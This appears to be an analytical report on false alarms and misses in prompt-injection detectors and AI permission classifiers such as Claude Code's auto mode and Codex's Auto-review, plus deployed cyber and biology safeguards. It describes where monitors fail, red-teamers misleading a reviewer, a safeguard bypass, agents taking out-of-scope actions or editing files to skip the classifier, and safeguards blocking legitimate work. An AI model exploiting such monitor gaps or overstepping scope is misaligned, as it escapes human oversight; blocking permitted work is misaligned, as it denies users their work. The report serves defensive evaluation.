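| Detector | Benign outputs flagged | Tasks stopped | Injections caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% / 66.9% | 69.1% / 80.3% | 0.5% / 10.1% |
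| PIGuard | 29.5% / 11.0% | 59.8% / 20.9% | 2.1% / 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% / 0.0% | 2.1% / 0.0% | 69.4% / 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 0.7% | 0.0% / 1.6% | 82.2% / 100.0% |

The first two columns use each detector's default threshold. For the last column, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the benign outputs in that test. This overstates how well the detectors would work in practice, because a company has to choose its threshold before it sees the data.

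The AgentDojo detection figures also rest on few outputs. Their 585 benign examples appear to be 195 distinct outputs, counted once for each of three attack templates, so one or two unusual outputs can determine where the 1% threshold falls. Those 195 are the outputs that contained no planted text, and PIGuard flagged a fifth of them. It flagged 29.5% of the full clean set, so it must have flagged about 42% of the clean versions of the other 144 outputs, which can contain text from outsiders, such as emails and calendar entries.

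### "Password updated."

PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to "Password updated.", which comes from an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns this text in a field named "message". If the flagged text were withheld, the agent might try to change the password again or give up. If the flag stopped the task instead, the bill would stay unpaid until a person stepped in.

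The output contains no instruction, and the bank's software generated all of it. Liu describes it as typical of the outputs that detectors wrongly flagged.

One possible cause is the word "password", which probably appears often in attacks that try to steal credentials. Another is the output's format. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs so that PIGuard saw only the values, its false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before (74% against 73%). Removing tables, badges and links from READMEs cut PIGuard's false positive rate on them from 24.6% to 5.6%. Format clearly has a large effect on PIGuard, but Liu doesn't report a score for the password message without its field name, so the cause of that error remains a guess.

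InjecGuard may flag machine formats because of how Li and Liu trained it. They found few attacks in formats such as JSON, CSV and log files in existing collections, so they generated 435 attacks in 17 such formats. Their benign examples came mostly from collections of instructions and chats. A detector could learn from this mixture to associate brackets and field names with attacks. Adding the 435 attacks raised the share of attacks caught from 70% to 76%, but it also raised the false alarm rate on NotInject from 25% to 36%. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the sentences in NotInject are mostly ordinary prose. Retraining on the 1,000 harmless sentences then lowered the NotInject rate to 13%, but most of those sentences were presumably ordinary prose too, so they may have done little to reduce false alarms on tool outputs.

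### What predicts a detector's behaviour?

A detector's false positive rate on ordinary text is a poor guide to its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but two thirds of τ-bench's tool outputs. Qualifire Sentinel showed the reverse pattern, flagging 18% of ordinary passages but only 0.9% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and none of τ-bench's.

Detectors rank more similarly across the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu ranked the detectors by false alarm rate on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The value was 0.67, so about five in six pairs of detectors came out in the same order on both benchmarks. The rates themselves can still differ widely. For example, a detector called Prismor flagged 6.5% of outputs on AgentDojo and 46% on τ-bench.

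Detection transferred much less well. PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA, where it caught 95% of injections at a 1% false positive rate, but one of the worst on AgentDojo, where it caught 2%. Its published training data include 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. Those inputs contain none of the attack strings in Liu's BIPIA test, but the test strings came from the same source and were placed in the same kinds of document.

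The form of the training text seems to matter more than whether it includes the same attacks. PIGuard's training data contain 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks it had seen in training and 56% of the nine it hadn't. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched the five relevant collections in its training data and found none of the benchmarks' attacks.

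Training data explains detection better than it explains false alarms. Sheltron, whose developers also trained it on agent-style text, flagged 10.6% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, while Prompt Guard 2, which has no stated training of that kind, flagged almost none. Horizon-Labs also differs from PIGuard in size and in how much text it can read at once. To isolate the effect of training data, someone would have to train the same model twice, once on chats and once on benign and malicious tool outputs.

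### Does it help to know the user's task?

A sentence such as "Send the invoice to Maria" is suspicious only if the user didn't ask for it. Liu therefore also tested two general-purpose language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as judges. Each judge received the user's request and one tool output, and had to say yes or no when asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested.

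At a 1% false positive rate, the judges caught 55% to 57% of injections on AgentDojo and 54% to 78% on τ-bench. They caught far more than PIGuard on AgentDojo, but fewer than Horizon-Labs on both benchmarks. At the default threshold, they stopped 9% to 10% of τ-bench tasks. The Llama model's training data end six months before AgentDojo's release, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Liu doesn't report testing the judges without the user's request, so some of their advantage over small detectors may come from being larger models.

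Liu compared Sheltron's performance with and without the user's request in its input slot for trusted text. Adding the request raised false alarms from 10.6% to 26% on AgentDojo and from 4.4% to 70% on τ-bench. Detection at a 1% false positive rate fell on both benchmarks. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use of the slot, and its developers may never have trained it on such inputs. Labeling a text as a tool result instead of the generic "other" did help, cutting false alarms on τ-bench from 86% to 4.4%.

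Liu's detection figures depend on how clever the attacker is, but the false alarm figures don't. All the attacks came from published templates, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would get more attacks through. The tool outputs came from simulations and are tidier than real web pages and program logs. Liu tested mostly small models that anyone can download, some after accepting a licence. The results are therefore weak evidence about closed commercial detectors or the ones Anthropic and OpenAI run inside their own agents.

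### Harmless text about security

The tools in AgentDojo and τ-bench return bank balances, flights and orders. A coding agent also reads advisories and bug reports that describe attacks. PIDS-Bench, published in September 2026, tests how detectors handle benign text on such subjects, though it uses prompts instead of tool outputs. Shire and Kim assembled its 1,472 harmless prompts, selecting 872 by topic from public collections of conversations and instructions and writing the other 600 to be as difficult as possible. Two people checked a sample of 200 prompts and agreed on whether the prompt was benign in 199 cases.

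On ordinary test data, the best detector that Shire and Kim trained, a version of DeBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.988 (F1 combines precision and the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect) and flagged 1.2% of benign prompts. But it flagged 31% of the public security-related prompts and 48% of those written for the test. ProtectAI v2 flagged 8% of the public prompts and 41% of those written for the test, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10% and 22%. Prompt Guard 2 also caught only 37% of the attacks in the ordinary test data.

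Prompt Guard 2's near-perfect record on AgentDojo and τ-bench may therefore not carry over to an agent that does security work. Shire and Kim chose every PIDS-Bench prompt for its subject or its difficulty, so the rates on that benchmark aren't estimates for everyday use either.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. In one training run, the DeBERTa detector gave 63% of the harmless security prompts a score of 0.1 or lower and 32% a score of 0.9 or higher, with few in between. With F1 kept at 0.95 or above, the lowest possible false positive rate on the public prompts averaged 23% across five runs.

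Extra training helped only with prompts that resembled the training examples. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security-related examples, the false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on prompts they wrote themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on public prompts. The detector had apparently learned what the new examples looked like, much as PIGuard had learned what BIPIA looked like. Training examples drawn from public conversations might work better, but Shire and Kim did not test them.

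Text that resembles an instruction caused many of the errors. Among the public prompts, the DeBERTa detector flagged 59% of those that assigned a role ("act as a…"), set up an imaginary situation or ordered the model to run something, compared with 25% of the rest. Format also affected the results. The detector flagged 38% of the full set of harmless security prompts in their original form. When Shire and Kim wrapped 333 of these prompts in JSON, it flagged 72% of them, and when they instead put a line resembling a system prompt in front of each one, it flagged 92%.

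### Tool outputs that do contain instructions

Some harmless outputs contain instructions that the agent has to follow. In the web-shop job, the release notes for a package might include an instruction to run a migration script before installing the new version. A detector that flags these notes has correctly detected an instruction but misclassified it as an attack.

The usual benchmarks rarely include helpful instructions in tool outputs, so a detector can do well on them by treating any command there as an attack, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life that an agent can't finish without following at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. When ProtectAI or PIGuard screened the tool outputs, the share of tasks the agent completed fell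 to nearly zero.

Every task depends on such an instruction, so a single false alarm on it is enough to ruin the task. False alarms would do less harm in ordinary work. But the result also suggests that Liu's clean outputs were an easy test in this respect. Horizon-Labs raised almost no false alarms on Liu's outputs, but *AgentDyn* did not test it. *AgentDyn* did test Prompt Guard 2, whose main weakness in those tasks was letting too many attacks through.

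None of these studies measured false alarms on the instructions that an orchestrator writes for a subagent. These instructions consist almost entirely of commands, so a detector that treats commands as suspicious would probably flag them. The subagent's answer could also trigger a false alarm, because it returns to the orchestrator as a tool output. In the web-shop job, that answer is a JSON report with named fields, full of security terms and sample attack inputs. It combines the features that caused false alarms in these tests, but nobody has published a false positive rate for such reports.

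## How do permission classifiers judge work that one agent hands to another?

Starting a subagent is one of the actions a permission classifier checks. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code have started in auto mode by default on every plan since version 2.1.283.

### Which actions reach the classifier?

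Claude Code runs many tool calls without sending them to the classifier. These include read-only lookups, edits inside the project folder and commands that the user has put on an allowlist. (In auto mode, Claude Code ignores the broadest allowlist rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most damaging commands through.) Anthropic exempts project edits on the theory that the developer can review them later through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including other shell commands, web fetches, edits outside the project and the instruction that starts a subagent.

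*SWE-BENIGN* (2026) is a dataset of 4,000 presumably harmless tool calls from real Claude Code sessions. Under auto mode's routing rules, 2,110 of the calls would go to a reviewer, and 2,051 of those are shell commands. The calls come from 61 people who had turned permission prompts off, so the split may differ for other users. The dataset is meant for measuring false alarms, but it contains only shell commands, reads, edits and writes, so it can't be used to measure how often a classifier wrongly blocks a delegation.

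### How the classifier decides

The classifier is a language model, and its prompt is a fixed template with three parts that customers can edit. The first lists trusted places. By default this is only the current code repository, but customers can add others, such as their company's cloud storage. The second has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, switching off logging and deploying to production. The third lists exceptions, such as pushing code to the branch the session is working on. The classifier checks an action against the block rules, then the exceptions, and then what the user asked for.

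The template requires a strict reading of the user's words. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. When an orchestrator delegates work, it makes many choices that its user never mentioned, so this rule could easily produce false alarms.

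In the first stage, the model answers yes or no in a single token. In the second, the same model gets the same text with an instruction to reason before it answers. Only the final instruction changes, so the service can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the tool outputs from the transcript its classifier reads. When Anthropic included them, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions (those where an agent goes further than its user wanted). Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to influence the verdict. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, leaving only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The user's messages therefore prevent many false alarms, but a subagent's session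 doesn't contain them.

Hiding the tool outputs also keeps planted text away from the classifier, but it is hard to say how much protection this adds in practice. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without it, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

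### Where did the job number come from?

The drawback is that the classifier can't check anything the agent has looked up. Anthropic's example is a command that cancels "job abc123". If the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in return for protection against injection. It has since given the classifier a few facts about the environment, such as whether the destination of an upload is public or private, but not general access to tool outputs.

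In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how the missing information affects permission decisions. They ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code) on operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded what the agents tried to do. Nine language models then judged 227 of these actions under the same procedure, with and without extra information. When the models received the tool outputs and the current owner and status of each target, they blocked 16% of authorised actions, down from 25%, but still approved about 60% of out-of-scope actions.

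So hiding tool outputs from the classifier causes some false alarms, at least on tasks like these. But the outputs contained no planted instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much security a classifier would lose by reading tool outputs.

The models still misjudged cancellations by job number after the researchers added a sentence to each request stating whose jobs the agent could cancel and in which environment. They approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them, because a command that contains only a job number doesn't show who owns the job. The missing ownership information also caused false alarms in Claude Code's own classifier. Of the eight false blocks it made after the researchers spelled out the scope, four were cancellations by job number.

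### Handing work to a subagent

Suppose the orchestrator in the web-shop job writes to its subagent, "Download the scanner's install script, run it and report what the scanner finds." The developer asked for a security check but didn't mention a scanner, and by default auto mode blocks downloading a script and immediately running it.

In the subagent's session, the delegating agent's instruction appears where the user's message normally would. To a classifier, the request for the install script would therefore appear to come from the user, and the subsequent command that fetches the script would look authorised.

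*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unneeded access different defences leave open to an agent, found a similar effect. To test auto mode, the researchers had to get Claude to propose particular tool calls. They first put the instruction for each call in the system prompt, and auto mode allowed some calls and denied others. When they put the same instruction in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call. The test didn't involve subagents, but it supports Anthropic's concern because text in the user's position had a large effect on the verdict.

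Claude Code therefore also runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates a task. The instruction is then still a tool call in the orchestrator's session, which also contains the developer's own sentence. The classifier can compare the two, detect that an agent chose the scanner, and block the subagent from starting.

The check at delegation has to catch problems that will be much harder to spot afterwards. If a user says "cancel my old job", the orchestrator might look up the job's ID and tell a subagent to cancel job abc123. The classifier has no information about where the ID came from, so it may block a correct one. If it allows the instruction, the ID appears in the subagent's session as part of what looks like the user's request. A wrong ID would then probably get past the classifier more easily than if the orchestrator had tried to cancel the job itself.

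Delegation can also cause false alarms when the orchestrator doesn't pass on a permission. A developer might say early in a session that the agent may push directly to the main branch, which auto mode otherwise blocks. If the orchestrator later writes only "fix the failing test and push", the subagent's classifier has no record of the developer's permission and may block the push. A permission in the project conventions file should survive, because the subagent loads its own copy of the file and the classifier reads it. Prohibitions can get lost in the same way, causing the classifier to miss a violation.

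Claude Code runs another check when the subagent finishes. The classifier reviews everything the subagent did before its report goes back to the orchestrator, because a subagent given a harmless instruction may then have read a web page that hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report with a security warning in front, so a false alarm here should do less damage than one at delegation. But the orchestrator may discount a sound report or repeat the work.

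These risks follow from the design, but how often they occur is unknown. Anthropic's published results don't give separate error rates for delegation and return, and the independent tests described below scored only commands and file changes.

### Anthropic's results from March 2026

Anthropic used three test sets. The 10,000 real tool calls all came from its own employees. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third set was 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, for example by uploading passwords or pushing code to an untrusted server.

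| | Benign calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% (850 of 10,000) | 6.6% (3 or 4 of 52) | 1.8% (18 of 1,000) |
| Both stages | 0.4% (40 of 10,000) | 17% (about 9 of 52) | 5.7% (57 of 1,000) |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms. It also let through about one in nine of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the first stage had caught. It can't catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed, because it only examines what the first stage has flagged.

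Whether this is a good exchange depends partly on how rare dangerous actions are. If we assume that 10 calls in 10,000 are overeager, the first stage alone would catch about nine of them and produce about 850 false alarms, which few people would want to work with. Both stages together would catch about eight and produce about 40 false alarms, so roughly one block in six would be correct.

The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on those 52 actions, so the first stage may do worse on new ones. The set can only include actions that somebody noticed. The leak results come from a larger sample, but generated attacks may not resemble the leaks in ordinary work.

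The false positive rate is based on many more calls, but Anthropic doesn't say whether those 10,000 calls include ones that skip the classifier. If about half skipped it, as in *SWE-BENIGN*, the classifier would have blocked roughly 0.8% of the benign calls it judged. Anthropic's employees may also phrase requests in ways that suit their own product, so the rate could be different for other users.

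In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code) as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. A classifier that required more explicit consent would miss fewer actions like this, but it would raise more false alarms by blocking work that users had requested in general terms. Anthropic says it tried rewording the classifier's prompt to fix the problem but found no version that did more good than harm.

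Customers' figures don't show how common false alarms are. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories on Anthropic's Claude website, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but a classifier with a 0.4% false positive rate would also have about a 10% chance of blocking at least one call in a session with 26 harmless calls, assuming the errors are independent. Most of Gusto's denials could therefore be mistakes, and someone would have to read them to find out.

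### An independent test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave the agent to work out what the user meant. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. Some requests name a single target, while others are as vague as a remark that some old jobs "could use attention". The targets that the agent is allowed to act on sit next to others with very similar names, and a reference answer for each request lists which targets are allowed and which are not.

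In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through these requests and attempted 253 actions that would have changed something.

| | Out-of-scope, blocked | Out-of-scope, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 out-of-scope actions, a false negative rate of 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones, a false positive rate of 20%. But more than a third of the actions were file edits that the classifier never judged. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder, and when Claude couldn't find the usual command, it edited the list directly. Of the actions the classifier did judge, it allowed 70% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 32% of the authorised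 ones.

That last figure is 80 times Anthropic's 0.4%, mainly because the two tests used very different work. Most of a coding agent's everyday work, such as running tests, raises no doubt about permission, whereas AmPermBench consists almost entirely of cases where permission is unclear. Ji and colleagues say that their rates and Anthropic's aren't directly comparable. Their figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will see a false alarm, but they suggest that false alarms are concentrated in certain kinds of work.

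Auto mode blocked 9% of authorised actions in low-impact environments and 35% in high-impact ones such as production. It still missed 75% of the out-of-scope actions in the high-impact group, so it seems to have become more cautious without becoming much better at telling authorised actions from out-of-scope ones. Service restarts accounted for 13 of the 22 false alarms. After some blocks, Claude retried the same restarts one at a time, so a single disagreement could count as several false alarms.

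The labels are another source of uncertainty. Claude Opus compared each action with the reference answer, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Changing the six disputed labels would hardly affect the overall miss rate. The reference answers themselves are a more serious concern. In a study published in November 2026, Yang and colleagues ran newer agents on the same 128 requests, and 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions in their runs broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. For instance, a request to delete old files for certain tickets might not say that files belonging to colleagues were off limits. This finding conflicts with Ji and colleagues' description of the reference answers as a mechanical application of what each request says.

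The 81% partly measures gaps in the requests, because no classifier could have applied a rule it had never received. Still, Anthropic's own template treats an agent's guess about a target as unauthorised, and by that standard many of the missed actions deserved a block or at least a question to the user. The false alarms may also partly reflect gaps in the requests. When a request doesn't say whose production jobs the agent may cancel, blocking the cancellation may be reasonable even if the reference answer permits it.

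### What happens when the request spells out the scope?

To test this, Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests as scope statements. One of these, in effect, limited the agent to deleting files in the development environment that belonged to the user alex and the project "auth". They then sent the same recorded actions back to each product's own checker.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
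|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, although the drop in Codex's false blocks could be chance. Moving a threshold or adding a second stage, by contrast, usually reduces false alarms only by allowing more misses. The earlier errors therefore apparently came more from missing information than from a poor setting. However, the scope statements came from the reference answers, so they were complete and correct, and real users would seldom write anything so exact.

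This suggests that the orchestrator's wording matters a great deal when it delegates work. An instruction that says whose jobs the subagent may cancel gives the subagent's classifier a scope to check actions against. But if the orchestrator guessed that scope, the classifier would enforce the guess as if the user had written it, and could block correct actions and approve wrong ones. Yang and colleagues didn't test subagents or scope statements that were partial or incorrect.

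The samples are small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code. Its classifier also varied between runs on identical requests, approving 13 of the 24 in the original run and 10 and 16 in two later ones. A blocked command may therefore pass on another attempt.

A stronger model didn't reliably help. When the researchers sent Claude Code's recorded checks to Claude Opus 5.5 instead of Sonnet 5, Opus refused all 197 that reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On 224 authorised actions from AgentDojo, the benchmark used in Liu's injection tests, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. The monitor's prompt, which is also machine-sent text, appears to have triggered another safeguard or the model's own caution. In a related procedure, Yang and colleagues also tested Opus with one second-stage field renamed. The restriction on asking models for their reasoning,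 described earlier, might explain why a field name would matter, but that is a guess.

### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

A person who approves each command can also make mistakes. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with 1,053 paid testers, in a study published in August 2026. The testers worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

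Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. The testers also grew less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but Anthropic reports no false positive rate for the study, and a classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting her own company's database. And the commands were clearly dangerous. On the harder, ambiguous cases in AmPermBench, auto mode missed most of the out-of-scope actions.

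Anthropic's data also show that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so their false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts they refuse, can't be much more than 3%. But manual approval interrupts the developer for every harmless command that needs permission, even if she approves it, and false positive rates don't count those interruptions.

### Codex's reviewer

Codex's Auto-review has the same purpose, but its reviewer gets more information. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer usually gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only commands, though it rarely does. In principle, it could find out that job abc123 belongs to the user. The drawback is that text from the agent or from a stranger's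 web page can reach the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues report that red-teamers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

OpenAI's documentation gives examples of requests that trigger a review, such as blocked network access or edits outside the permitted folders, but starting a subagent isn't among them. Codex presumably relies on checking what a subagent does when it tries to leave the sandbox, but the documentation doesn't specify how the reviewer treats an orchestrator's instruction.

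Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the escalated actions that users had approved in OpenAI's internal traffic. The remaining 0.9% is closer to a false positive rate than the earlier snapshot of seven denials, and it would be one if every action users approved was harmless. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a user's approval is weak evidence that an action was safe. On artificial test cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks involving leaked secrets, uploads or remote code.

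In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Codex had the fewest false blocks and the most misses. On the original AmPermBench requests, it blocked 10% of authorised actions and approved 93% of out-of-scope ones, while Claude Code blocked 37% and approved 54%. On AgentDojo, Codex blocked under 1% of authorised actions, compared with about 12% for Claude Code. Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the products didn't judge the same set of actions.

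Part of the difference may come from how Codex combines two ratings, one for how clearly the user authorised an action and one for how much harm it could do. Even after the researchers spelled out the scope, Codex approved 16 of 30 out-of-scope actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk. Its explanations usually mentioned that the effects were small or reversible. A reviewer that approves small unauthorised actions will raise fewer false alarms, but agents will sometimes delete or restart things the user never mentioned.

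*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a blog post about Codex, reports a sudden rise in false alarms. It says that an update on 9 July 2026 changed the reviewer's prompt, after which the reviewer treated ordinary pushes to private repositories as data theft. The post quotes OpenAI's release note of 13 July, which says that the company restored the previous review policy "after rolling back a prompting regression". As quoted, the note doesn't mention blocked pushes or false alarms, so it supports the rollback but not the claim that the prompt change caused the false alarms. Most of the user complaints the post lists are about OpenAI's separate cyber classifier, which can reroute or hide responses, so they aren't evidence about Auto-review.

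## How often have deployed safeguards stopped legitimate work?

No developer seems to have published a false positive rate for its content classifiers on ordinary agent work. There are some company figures, a few small outside tests and many user complaints, nearly all from 2026. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which said when it launched Fable 5 in June that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That share includes the many triggers that Anthropic intended.

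### What Anthropic set out to block

As an invented example of the safety margin, suppose a classifier scores each request for risk from 0 to 1, and nearly all dangerous requests score above 0.8. If Anthropic blocked only requests above 0.8, it would miss the few dangerous ones that score lower, and an attacker who found a wording that lowered the score by 0.2 would get many more through. If Anthropic blocked everything above 0.4 instead, a request whose score dropped from 0.9 to 0.7 would still be blocked. The safety margin is the range between 0.4 and 0.8, and most requests in it come from people with harmless purposes.

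Anthropic says it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the extra blocks to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. It also argues that the margin limits the damage from most jailbreaks (prompts that trick a safeguard), because a minor one only lets through requests within the margin, which are mostly harmless.

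In July, Anthropic described the four categories of cyber use that it trains its classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, debugging malware, tampering with logs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
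| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

Some of these distinctions are fine, such as the one between debugging, which is benign, and debugging malware, which is prohibited. A developer tracing a crash in a C program may discuss buffer overflows and memory addresses in much the same words as someone writing an exploit. Anthropic says that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. A classifier can seldom determine that from the text, especially when an orchestrator wrote the instruction.

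Anthropic's biology safeguards were much less precise. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and later described this as blocking "almost all biology queries". It says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It narrowed the biology safeguards in August.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic based the 5% figure on what it called early data. It published the figure on 9 June, the day it released the model, so most of the sessions presumably took place before the public had access. Early testers may have used the model differently from later customers.

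The figure also depends on what people asked about. Nearly every biology request fell back, yet more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, so few sessions can have involved biology. The average can be low even if some people run into the safeguards constantly, like the global-health researcher whose sessions switched models after he typed "hello!"

Some interventions wouldn't have appeared in the figure. According to an Anthropic statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the launch safeguards on developing frontier language models worked invisibly and didn't switch to another model.

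The figure soon went out of date. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. It restored access on 1 July with a new cyber classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

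Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more benign requests "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but didn't say how many more. Since debugging is on its list of benign uses, the July change increased blocks on work that Anthropic wants to allow. The June figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often Claude Code users ran into the cyber safeguards over the summer.

The next figures came with Fable 5.1 in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. It doesn't give the earlier rates. A 60% cut would leave 2 interventions per 100 sessions if there had been 5 before, and 20 if there had been 50.

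According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyber work. It counts only unintended blocks as false positives here, so the comparison may leave out harmless requests that the margin blocks intentionally.

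Anthropic's safeguards probably produce more false positives in cybersecurity than in biology, distillation or frontier model development. On a help page, Anthropic lists those three as the categories with its lowest false positive rates and says it charges for early refusals in them. It must therefore have some measure of false positives by category. On the same page, it warns people who use Fable 5 or 5.1 for routine cybersecurity tasks to expect high fallback rates.

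### A benchmark gap caused by the safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores gives some idea of how much work the safeguards interrupt. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult agent tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The tasks cover computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and graphics chip performance, none of which, paddo points out, is cybersecurity.

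The gap equals about three and a half tasks out of 66. The safeguards may have interrupted more tasks than that, because an interruption doesn't change the score if Mythos 5.1 would have failed the task anyway or if the fallback model solved it.

paddo considers the gap real because the standard error is about two points per model. That is too confident if the scores are all one has to go on. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, and a gap of 5.1 could still be chance. The footnote is better evidence, since Anthropic could check which tasks its safeguards had interrupted. The word "earlier" suggests that customers got a more precise version than the one in the test.

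This is probably the clearest evidence from a company that a cyber classifier has stopped legitimate agent work in other fields. However, these are hard technical tasks, and someone who uses an agent to maintain a web shop might see far fewer interruptions.

### What outsiders measured

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is the most detailed outside test, and used the 120 multiple-choice questions described earlier. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions, so Fable 5's safeguards caused the blocks, not Claude Code or the wording of the prompt. The last column of the table below gives the 95% range for each rate, calculated as if the questions were a random sample of their subject.

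| Subject | Blocked | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27–79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0–8% |

The blocked questions included two with answers that nobody could use to build a weapon, one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how long muscles take to recover their energy stores after hard exercise.

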